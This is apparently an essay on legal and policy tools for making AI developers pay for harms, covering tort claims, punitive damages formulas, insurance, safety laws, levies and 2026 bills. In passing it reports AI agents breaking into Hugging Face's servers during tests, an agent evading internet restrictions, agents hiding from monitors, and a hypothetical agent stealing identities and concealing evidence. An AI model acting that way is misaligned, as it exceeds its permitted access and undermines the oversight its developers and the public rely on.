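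The failure to take care is often the hardest part of a claim to prove. Weil (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Liability* that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether he should have bought a smaller car. He expects courts to ask similarly whether an AI developer followed established safety practices, not whether it should have built the model at all. If nobody knows how to make a system safe, the victim can't easily name a precaution that would have prevented the harm.

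Hugging Face could name a precaution that OpenAI failed to take, the monitoring software it did not use in its tests. In 2024, GovAI described a similar hypothetical case, in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm and the worm escapes from the test environment. GovAI thought the developer could plausibly be legally liable.

Negligence law protects people's bodies and property, but covers purely financial or emotional losses only in narrow circumstances. If a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, Ramakrishnan notes, the customer may have no claim in negligence against anyone. Hugging Face could have the same problem recovering its cleanup costs, unless a court treated the break-in as property damage. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts should expand the duty of care to cover AI agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a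 person did it. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction alone.

Victims of misuse have to show that the developer could have foreseen it. A company that has publicly warned investors about catastrophic risks will find it hard to argue that a catastrophe was unforeseeable. But courts have sometimes shielded gun manufacturers even from claims about foreseeable misuse, according to GovAI, and they could do the same for AI developers. Many victims will never bring a claim. For example, someone whose bank password is stolen may not find out that the criminal used AI.

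*Product liability* is the law on defective goods. Software might not count as a product, and Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly settled the question. The plaintiff must also prove a defect, and in AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil explains why that is difficult. Makers are strictly liable, meaning liable even if they took every care, when an item is made incorrectly. But every copy of a model is normally the same, so its faults are usually faults of design. The plaintiff then has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which again requires her to name a precaution that nobody may know.

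Product liability also applies only to things that a company sells or distributes commercially. OpenAI was testing unreleased models in July, so Hugging Face probably could not bring a product liability claim.

The third route is strict liability for *abnormally dangerous activities*, such as storing explosives in a town or keeping wild animals. People who do these things must pay for the resulting harm, however careful they were. According to GovAI, judges consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Frontier AI might qualify, because few firms build it and the risks may be unusually large, but courts are reluctant to add to the list. Weil thinks adding AI would be a modest step, but he doesn't expect judges to do so unless they better understand the danger.

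Strict liability resembles McMahan's view that even a careful driver is responsible for a risk he chose to impose. Someone who thinks that only blameworthy people should pay will find strict liability too harsh. But it gives developers a reason to look for new precautions, whereas under negligence they are unlikely to be held liable if they use the established ones.

| Legal claim | What the plaintiff must prove | Main difficulty with AI | Does it cover a test of an unreleased model? |
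|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed her a duty, failed to take reasonable care and so injured her | Naming a precaution that would have worked | Yes |
| Product liability | A defect in a commercial product injured her | Software may not be a product, and nobody may know a safer design | Probably not |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | The activity belongs on the list, and its special danger injured her | Courts rarely add to the list | Yes, if the court puts testing on the list |

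### Damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

These claims are of little use after a very large disaster, which might ruin the developer or destroy the courts. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that such disasters account for most of the expected harm from AI. He calls a risk *uninsurable* if it is too large for anyone to pay for, and proposes charging developers for these risks indirectly. When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests the harm could have been much worse, the court would add *punitive damages*, which are damages beyond the victim's loss.

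Weil returns to his example of an AI system that tricks people into joining a clinical trial. Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

The less likely the smaller accident was, the larger the award should be. Suppose launching a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $10 billion. There is also a 10 percent chance of an accident that does $100 million of damage and reveals the danger. If the jury would add $10 billion after that accident, the developer expects at launch to pay only $1 billion of it, because nine times out of ten there is no accident and no lawsuit. To make the developer expect to pay the full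 $10 billion, the jury would have to add $100 billion.

Weil's formula appears in his *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the plaintiff's punitive award and N is the expected uninsurable harm, so here N is $10 billion. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, which is $100 million if there is one victim. The last fraction compares how closely this accident is connected to the catastrophe with the average for such accidents. If only one accident is possible, the fraction is 1.

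The result depends on CT, which Weil defines as the total compensable harm that one would expect from the developer's conduct. Before the launch, that is 10 percent of $100 million, or $10 million. CP divided by CT is then 10, and the award is $100 billion, which is the right amount. But Weil also writes that finding CT is a matter of estimating how much harm the system has actually done. That would be $100 million, which makes the fraction 1 and the award $10 billion. His clinical trial example uses this second definition, since the plaintiffs together receive exactly the expected cost of the catastrophe. That is enough only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. A legislature that adopted the formula would need to specify the first definition, or developers would pay too little.

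The last fraction rewards precautions that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a measure that halves the plaintiff's expected injury also cuts the chance of catastrophe by 10 percent. The *elasticity*, EP, is then 0.2, because 10 percent is a fifth of 50 percent. It would probably be high for someone injured by an agent that was hiding from its monitors, and low for someone given bad cooking advice. Without this adjustment, a developer could cut its bill by preventing trivial accidents while leaving the risk of catastrophe unchanged.

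American courts are unlikely to adopt the scheme on their own. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil concedes that victims could rarely prove either in cases of AI harm. The economists Polinsky and Shavell argued long ago that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes payment. Courts did not follow them, and Weil told AXRP that he doesn't expect to persuade them either.

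Constitutional limits on punitive damages are a further obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that these damages should rarely exceed nine times the victim's actual loss. They are 200 times the loss in Weil's clinical trial example and 1,000 times in the example of the $100 billion award. A state legislature could remove the requirement of recklessness. Weil also thinks a statute could ease the constitutional problem by warning companies in advance, but the Supreme Court might disagree.

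Juries would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. If they put it at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the award would fall from $100 billion to $1 billion. Weil wants juries to estimate what a reasonable developer would have believed at launch, with help from experts who test what the model can do and how likely it is to do it. He adds that errors matter little as long as they aren't biased in one direction, since developers respond to the average. But juries' errors may be biased when the defendant is one of the richest companies in the world.

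### When the developer cannot pay

Suppose the dam owner has only $20 million. After a flood he would owe $5 billion but could lose only that $20 million, so his expected loss is 2 percent of it, or $400,000. Lowering the water would cost him $1 million, so he leaves it high. People who can't pay the damages they would owe are *judgment-proof*, and the threat of a lawsuit deters them too little.

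Weil's scheme only partly solves this problem. In the example, a developer that can pay at most $30 billion would expect to lose $3 billion through the award, although the risk is $10 billion. The rarer the smaller accident, the larger the award and the richer the company has to be to pay it. If the accident had a 1 percent chance instead of 10, the award would need to be $1 trillion.

Friedman (2025) argues in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that no single AI company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina cost an estimated $125 billion, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Trout (2025) finds little evidence in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the major developers are judgment-proof, because they control enormous assets. Both claims can be true, depending on the size of the disaster. A company with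 Anthropic's $131 billion could just about pay for another Katrina, but less than 1 percent of the cost of another pandemic.

**Compulsory insurance** would make the developer pay in advance. If the dam owner had to insure himself for the full $5 billion, a premium covering the risk would be at least $100 million a year while the water was high. He would lower the water to get a cheaper policy. For AI, Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could release a model only if an insurer sold it an affordable policy or its investors put up the money instead.

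Mandatory insurance would also affect executives who think talk of catastrophe is nonsense. They won't fear damages for one, but they would still have to pay a premium set by an insurer who might take the risk seriously. GovAI describes a related danger, the *winner's curse*, in which the firms most eager to release models are those that underestimate the risk, not those with the safest models.

But insurers may be unwilling to sell this coverage. Weil told AXRP that existing policies tend to stop at about $10 billion. Insurers usually insist on a cap, and they may be unable to price a risk whose size is deeply uncertain. If none of them would sell a policy, the rule would effectively ban any developer that couldn't raise the money itself. Weil accepts that result, but a legislature might not.

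**Capped liability** has applied to nuclear power in the United States since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires operators to buy insurance and limits their legal liability. The public bears the risk of any larger losses. Trout has proposed a related system for AI. Developers would be liable, up to a limit, for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents whether or not they were at fault, and nobody else in the supply chain could be sued for them. Victims would know whom to sue, and one insurer could see the whole risk.

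A liability cap can still leave enough incentive to take precautions. If the dam owner's liability stopped at $500 million, his expected liability would be $10 million, and he would still spend $1 million to avoid it. But if making the dam safe cost $20 million, he would refuse, even though the precaution would be worth $100 million to the villagers. Weil rejects the nuclear model for a related reason. Regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so a cap does limited damage, but nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe. He wants developers to bear the whole risk so that they keep looking for ways to reduce it.

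Friedman proposes **shared residual liability**. If a frontier company caused a catastrophe that it couldn't fully pay for, the other frontier companies would have to pay the rest. Each one's share would depend on how risky it is, judged by measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. He takes the idea from the funds that American insurers must support in case one of them goes bankrupt.

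Suppose a company causes $200 billion of damage and has only $50 billion. If other developers had to cover the rest, they would owe $150 billion, and one with a fifth of the remaining risk would pay $30 billion. That developer would therefore have a reason to watch its rivals and give them its best safety tools. Today a company that shares such a tool helps its competitors and gains little.

Companies might also take more risks if others will pay for part of the damage. Friedman's main safeguard is that others pay only when the liable company has nothing left. He adds that, under ordinary tort law, the public already bears whatever a bankrupt company can't pay. Moving that loss to the rest of the industry at least puts it on people who can do something about it.

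Fairness is a bigger problem for the moral argument. A careful developer could lose $30 billion because of something a rival did against its advice. The developer would not be liable for that harm under most accounts of liability considered earlier, although it might be partly liable under the duty account because it profits from the same technology. Friedman's formula would charge safer firms less, but revenue and computing power measure a company's size better than its care. And the whole industry couldn't pay for a $16 trillion disaster.

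### When insurance reduces risk

Insurance can make people less careful, because someone else will pay if things go wrong. This problem, known as *moral hazard*, could defeat the purpose of making developers buy a policy. Trout asks when insurers reduce risk enough to outweigh it. They can charge safer firms less, inspect them, refuse to cover reckless ones, make firms bear part of every loss and pay for safety research. In some industries they have done these things well, but in others they have undercharged to win customers, or encouraged firms to satisfy checklists rather than reduce risk, and to hide information.

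He answers that insurance helps most where other pressures are weak. If a chatbot gives customers bad answers, they can leave, so the developer already has a reason to fix it. But a developer whose model injures strangers loses fewer customers, and managers who expect to move on in a few years have little reason to spend money on preventing a rare disaster. An insurance premium makes them pay for that risk every year.

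Trout finds several other reasons why frontier developers do too little about catastrophic risk. Safety research has high upfront costs, and rivals can copy the results. Companies are racing for market share, and their founders tend to be overconfident. One company's disaster would also damage the others' reputations. An insurer covering all the major developers could pay for research that none of them would do alone.

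Ordinary insurance won't do this. Developers' existing policies probably cover most of the small accidents seen so far, such as a software agent making a costly mistake. But they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap each claim, so Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe. He recommends a narrow compulsory scheme for catastrophic risks at the few leading developers, run by one specialised insurer, ideally a *mutual* (an insurer owned by its customers). He would bar *pure captives*, insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, because the company would not be accountable to anyone else.

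Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he states that it did not pay for the research. His case relies partly on rules that make insurers plan for rare events. European insurers must hold enough money to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5 percent confidence, but an insurer could meet that standard and still be unable to pay for a 1 in 1,000 catastrophe. So insurance may work best for disasters that are large but plausible, like a cyberattack that costs $50 billion. Liability for a catastrophe that killed everyone would give an insurer no more reason for caution than it gives a developer, since neither would survive to pay the claims.

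### Lawsuits and bills so far

Most early lawsuits have little to do with catastrophe. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's claim that a chatbot contributed to her son's suicide, and accepted that the app could be a product. Bloomberg Law reported in January 2026 that Character Technologies and Google had agreed to settle that case and four similar ones. Ramakrishnan lists suits against OpenAI over ChatGPT, including seven filed on one day in November 2025. In another, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a man's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and that he then killed her.

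Most tort claims settle, which compensates the victims but leaves the law unclear. These suits give developers a strong reason to protect vulnerable users, but the resulting precautions may do nothing to stop a swarm of AI agents from breaking into other companies' servers.

Some legal questions have become clearer. California has barred companies from arguing in their defense that their AI acted on its own. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) reports general agreement that Section 230, which protects websites from claims over what their users post, does not protect companies from claims over text their AI writes.

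After the summer's break-ins, Congress turned to the harm AI can do to outsiders. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI at a Senate subcommittee hearing on September 30, 2026. The Republican senator Josh Hawley compared AI to any other product whose maker should pay if it shuts down a bank or a hospital. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he did not know whether AI threatens humanity's existence, but the break-ins were reason enough for his bill.

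Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have since introduced that bill (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face lawsuits and prosecution if they failed to install reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Attorneys general could also go to court to block an attempted offence. That power matters for the argument about priorities because it could force a developer to act before anyone suffers a loss.

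Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on October 7. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The Senate Commerce Committee's top Democrat published a framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day, according to Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

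In March, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn published a draft bill, the Trump America AI Act, that addresses the difficulty of proving a defect. It would let victims sue developers for negligence or under strict liability. They would not need to show that a safer design existed if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable" (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*).

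None of these proposals was law by October 7, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. States can still pass their own laws. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill for cases in which an AI system does something that would be a tort if a person did it. In his example, a user asks an agent to start a profitable business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides the evidence. If neither the user nor anyone who modified the system could have foreseen this, the developer would pay.

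The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Courts may presume a defect when the case is too technically complex for the victim to prove one, or when the company withholds evidence. But the directive covers injuries and losses to individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not sue under it.

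### Objections to relying on courts

The threat of damages could discourage useful work. Suppose a model would earn its developer $1 billion, give other people $10 billion of benefits they don't pay for, and cause an expected $2 billion of harm to outsiders. Releasing it would do $9 billion of good overall, but under strict liability the developer would expect to lose $1 billion, so it wouldn't release the model. Under negligence, it could release the model without owing damages as long as it took reasonable care. This is one reason Ramakrishnan prefers negligence.

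Weil answers that the government can subsidise useful AI directly, and that letting companies ignore the risks they create is a poorly targeted subsidy. In the example, a grant of a little more than $1 billion would be enough. But officials would have to identify which models deserve the money, and Weil doubts that they understand AI well enough to write safety rules. His reply is stronger when a cheap precaution would remove most of the risk, because the developer can then take that precaution and still release the model.

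Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, worries that states will write different rules and that small developers won't be able to keep up with them. Weil replies that strict liability has no list of requirements to follow, so it creates the same incentive everywhere. But juries in different states would still award different amounts.

Judges and juries are not AI experts, and many of the experts who could advise them have close ties to the companies, as GovAI notes. Weil points out that juries hear technical evidence in many other fields. They also decide after a system has failed, when people know more about it than a regulator could have beforehand. Under strict liability, they don't have to decide whether the developer took enough care, which is often the most technical question. But Weil's punitive damages would require juries to estimate the probability of a catastrophe,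 which is harder.

Another objection is that damages add nothing because no executive wants to destroy the world. Daniel Filan put a version of this to Weil in an AXRP interview. Weil replied with the example of a bet that has a one in a million chance of destroying the world and a 50 percent chance of earning the company $100 billion. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, the expected loss to everyone is $80 billion, against an expected gain of $50 billion. The company's owners stand to lose only their own lives and fortunes. If they value those at $1 trillion, their expected loss is $1 million, so they would take the bet.

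The threat of damages deters an executive who believes in the danger and counts mainly his own losses, but not one who thinks the chance of harm is zero, unless he expects a jury to disagree with him. Weil's proposal therefore also needs compulsory insurance.

Damages may also come too late. Even Weil's scheme depends on a smaller accident happening before the catastrophe, or at least a good chance of one, but a capable system might behave well until nobody could stop it. Events in the summer of 2026 give his scheme some support, since the agents at OpenAI revealed their behaviour while the damage was small. But developers might get better at preventing embarrassing accidents without getting better at preventing the worst ones. Weil concedes that his scheme would then give them too little reason to be careful.

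He also concedes that American damages don't restrain developers in other countries and would lose much of their force if governments took over AI development. Some harms have no defendant. For example, a company might publish a model that its rivals learn from and feel pressed to hurry after seeing, and one of those rivals might then cause a disaster.

The most worrying problem is that the threat of damages can make developers hide what they know. A company that looks for dangers creates documents that a plaintiff will use against it. Ramakrishnan calls this effect especially disturbing because society depends on developers to discover the risks. OpenAI let outside investigators look into the July attack, but a company that expected their report to support a $100 billion award might have kept them out.

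GovAI suggests that legislators could require companies to investigate and record risks, or treat doing so as evidence of care. It also suggests strict liability, since a plaintiff who doesn't need to prove carelessness has less use for internal documents. Strict liability would not be enough for Weil's punitive damages, because the award depends on what the developer knew or should have known about the chance of catastrophe. Ramakrishnan concludes that no change to tort law can solve the problem. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check, before anyone is harmed, that developers are investigating and reducing the risks.

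## Making developers pay through regulation, levies and market pressure

Under a system of lawsuits, the dam owner decides how careful to be. A regulator could order him to hire an independent engineer every year, publish her report and lower the water if she finds a danger. He would pay for this before any flood, even if he doubted the danger or could not afford $5 billion in damages. Governments can regulate AI developers in the same way. They can also charge developers a levy and spend it on safety work, while customers, investors and employees can press developers to spend more of their own money on it.

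### Safety laws and what they cost

The European Union's AI Act carries the heaviest fines. It requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to test and secure them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents.

American states require less of developers. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* describes SB 53 as a bill that would require large developers to publish security policies, disclose risk analyses, report security incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. California enacted it in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois has its own law, SB 315.

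Congress has passed nothing comparable. One bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year.

| Law or bill | What the developer must pay for | Largest fine | Who enforces it |
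|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Tests, risk reduction, security, incident reports | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans, risk analyses, incident reports | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plans, incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general |
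| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A working shutdown mechanism, incident reports | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | Department of Homeland Security |

For a careful developer, the main cost of these laws is the work of complying. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that bringing a typical high-risk system into line with the AI Act would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Those figures are for products like software that screens job applicants, so they are a poor guide to the cost for frontier models. If a frontier developer needed 200 more people to comply, at $1 million each per year, it would spend $200 million a year, which is a deliberately high guess. That would be about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue at the annual rate reported in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*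 (2026).

Fines matter because a company could skip the work. At that revenue, the largest European fine would be nearly $2 billion, so a company that skipped $200 million of work would lose money on average if its chance of paying the full fine were above about one in ten. California's maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. That fine alone would not persuade a company to do the work, though several violations would cost more and no company wants a court to find that it hid a risk.

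The Kill Switch Act has a similar weakness. Anthropic takes in about $178 million a day, so a company of its size could defy an order to shut down, pay $20 million a day and still make money. The bill also excludes incidents that happen during structured testing, and systems that developers don't offer to other people. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it probably wouldn't have covered that breach, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

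Audits have a different limitation, because they pay for finding a danger but not for fixing it. An audit protects nobody if the developer can ignore its findings. Miranda Bogen, who studies AI governance at the Center for Democracy & Technology, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan proposal, aims to address this with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

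Technology companies also object to following many different state laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes no company directly on this point but reports that Matt Schruers, who heads an industry association, thinks inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most and may drive some services out of a state. This is a reasonable worry about laws on chatbots or age checks, but a weaker objection to frontier safety laws, which can exempt small companies by setting a minimum revenue.

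*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) instead proposes optional oversight, in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Victims could no longer sue a certified developer in tort when its customers misuse its models. Suppose certification costs $50 million a year and frees the developer from $200 million a year in expected damages. The developer gains $150 million, and the victims of misuse lose $200 million unless the certified precautions prevent that much harm. Whether the scheme makes developers pay more or less therefore depends on how strict the certifiers are. Ball wants several certifiers to compete, with safeguards to stop them lowering their standards to attract developers.

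### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill, the AEGIS Act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the policy framework behind it applies only to companies that have very large models and either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. These companies would have to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents to the Department of Commerce and let outside evaluators review them regularly. The bill would therefore put the cost of many precautions on developers, and its critics object mainly to the limits it places on everyone else.

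Under the bill described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other agency could suspend a model.

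A flood from the dam would kill 500 people, ten times the bill's threshold. But a 2 percent chance over a year is hardly imminent, so under a test like this a judge probably couldn't order the owner to lower the water until the dam had begun to crack. The test would suit emergencies better than risks that are worth paying to prevent.

Nathan Calvin, whose criticism appears in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, adds that Commerce would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, but the bill lists no considerations in favor of the order. Calvin thinks the bill would leave people less protected than under existing law.

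Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, is less critical. He calls the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies have offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July that gives the government much stronger powers to write rules and to shut models down in an emergency. He can see a reason to weaken those powers, because a president who disliked a company could abuse them. Anthropic has some cause for concern, because in June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

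The next disagreement is about who checks the developers. Under the draft, a developer could pay its own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on what they found. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls this a conflict of interest. Bullock worries that evaluators would need only to register with Commerce, not get a licence, so they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. He does credit the draft with giving evaluators continuing work and better access to information than the FRONTIER Act does.

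Premise 1 implies that developers should pay for the evaluation, but it's a problem if they also choose the evaluators. The Commerce Department could hire the evaluators at the developers' expense, just as the village hires its own engineer with the dam owner's money.

The third dispute is about *pre-emption*, because the draft federal law would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that most Democrats resist weakening the safeguards that California, Illinois and New York have enacted. Calvin thinks the draft would also stop state courts from suspending a dangerous model.

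Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino says the draft went to a small number of congressional offices and leaves out some things the company wants. He says pre-emption should be narrow and that the draft keeps state common law on liability, so the lawsuits that tort scholars rely on would survive. He also promises to make it clearer that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models.

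Six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed stricter rules. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in many areas. He would let the authorities stop the training and internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. Common Dreams reports that some safety experts think even these rules would not stop the most dangerous advances.

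Other bills have moved the same way. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding new duties in the same three areas as Anthropic's draft (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, is now rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by President Trump.

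### Levies and superfunds

Developers pay a levy even if they break no rules. A government could take a share of each company's AI revenue, or of its spending on large training runs, and use the money for inspectors and safety research. A 1% levy on $65 billion would raise $650 million a year from Anthropic alone.

Levies are a sensible way to fund safety research that no single company wants to pay for, but they do less to change how companies behave. If the dam owner must hand over 1 percent of his electricity sales, he still has almost as much reason to keep the water high. A levy on training would give developers a reason to train fewer or smaller models, but it would discourage a carefully monitored run as much as a reckless one.

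Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed something close to a levy. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework that would require every AI company, a term it doesn't yet define, to hold a public charter and renew it every ten years. Charter fees would fund a new federal authority to oversee the companies and manage testing, so the companies, not taxpayers, would pay for supervision. Executives would have to certify every quarter that their company was complying with safety rules, and could face perjury charges if they lied.

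Under a *superfund*, companies pay for damage after it occurs. Kevin Frazier's proposal in Tech Policy Press follows a Vermont climate law, which charges companies that emitted more than about a billion metric tons of greenhouse gases over some twenty years. Each pays in proportion to the cost it imposed on the state, regardless of fault, and Vermont spends the money on repairs and on preparing for future damage. Frazier suggests that AI developers could similarly pay part of what governments spend on recovering from AI-assisted cyberattacks. He would also charge large employers that replace workers with AI for some of the cost of helping the unemployed.

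Dividing the costs among companies is harder for AI than for climate change. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two AI models with the same number of users may cause very different amounts of harm. Frazier admits it is "a big assumption" that anyone could trace a meaningful share of attacks to AI. He also expects companies to argue that such a law punishes them for conduct that was legal at the time. New York followed Vermont with a climate law that seeks $75 billion over 25 years, and in 2025 the federal government sued to block both states' laws.

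The original Superfund, a 1980 American law on toxic waste, is a stronger precedent. Taxes on the oil and chemical industries went into a trust fund. The government could use the fund to clean up a dangerous site at once and then bill those responsible, even if they had been careful and dumped the waste legally. Anyone who refused a clean-up order without good cause could owe three times the cost. This resembles the charity that builds the embankment now and bills the owner later, except that the government has a clear right to its money back.

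The taxes lapsed at the end of 1995. As the fund ran down, ordinary taxpayers paid more of the cost of sites where no responsible party could pay, until Congress restored the taxes in 2021 and 2022. An AI fund could also come to rely on ordinary taxpayers if developers persuaded a later Congress to let the levy expire.

A superfund would help with the worst risks, such as extinction, only if it spent its money beforehand, because nobody could clean up afterwards. It could bill developers for what governments had spent on incidents like the July attack and use the money for prevention.

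### Customers, investors and employees

Customers can ask for precautions without any new law. Baker Botts advises businesses that depend on AI to discuss safety testing, incident reporting and security with their suppliers, and expects these subjects to shape future contracts. A bank will insist that an AI agent doesn't leak its customers' data, but it has much less reason to pay extra so that the agent's successor doesn't break into a stranger's servers. Insurers could also add conditions, but developers' existing cover mostly excludes catastrophes.

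Unlike most customers, governments are supposed to care about people who aren't party to the purchase. They can put strong pressure on developers through procurement, as the Trump administration did in February when it banned Anthropic from the Pentagon. But such a ban gives a developer reason to spend money on precautions only if the government asks for them and lifts the ban once they are in place.

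Investors used to have more influence. In 2017, the funder Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's head got a seat on OpenAI's board. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so $30 million would have bought about 0.04% of the shares sold.

Shareholders might still reward caution. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay. But traders may have been reacting to his statement, in the essay announcing the delay, that Claude had helped the company replace outside software with its own. According to Mynavi News, shares of software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe fell that day.

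Protecting whistleblowers makes developers' other duties easier to enforce, since an engineer is more likely than an inspector to know that a company has left its monitors off. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks without retaliation. SB 53 and Anthropic's draft bill both include whistleblower protections.

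Public opinion affects developers mainly through politicians. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 percent of Americans think AI has developed too fast, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). After the November elections, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reported that voters had passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. Those measures make it more expensive to build AI, but they respond to concerns about power and water and don't make models safer.

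### What developers have accepted so far

Developers paused or delayed work several times in 2026 without a court ordering them to. After the July attack, OpenAI paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*. After an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions on September 20, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). AP linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites.

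OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explains that the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had set.

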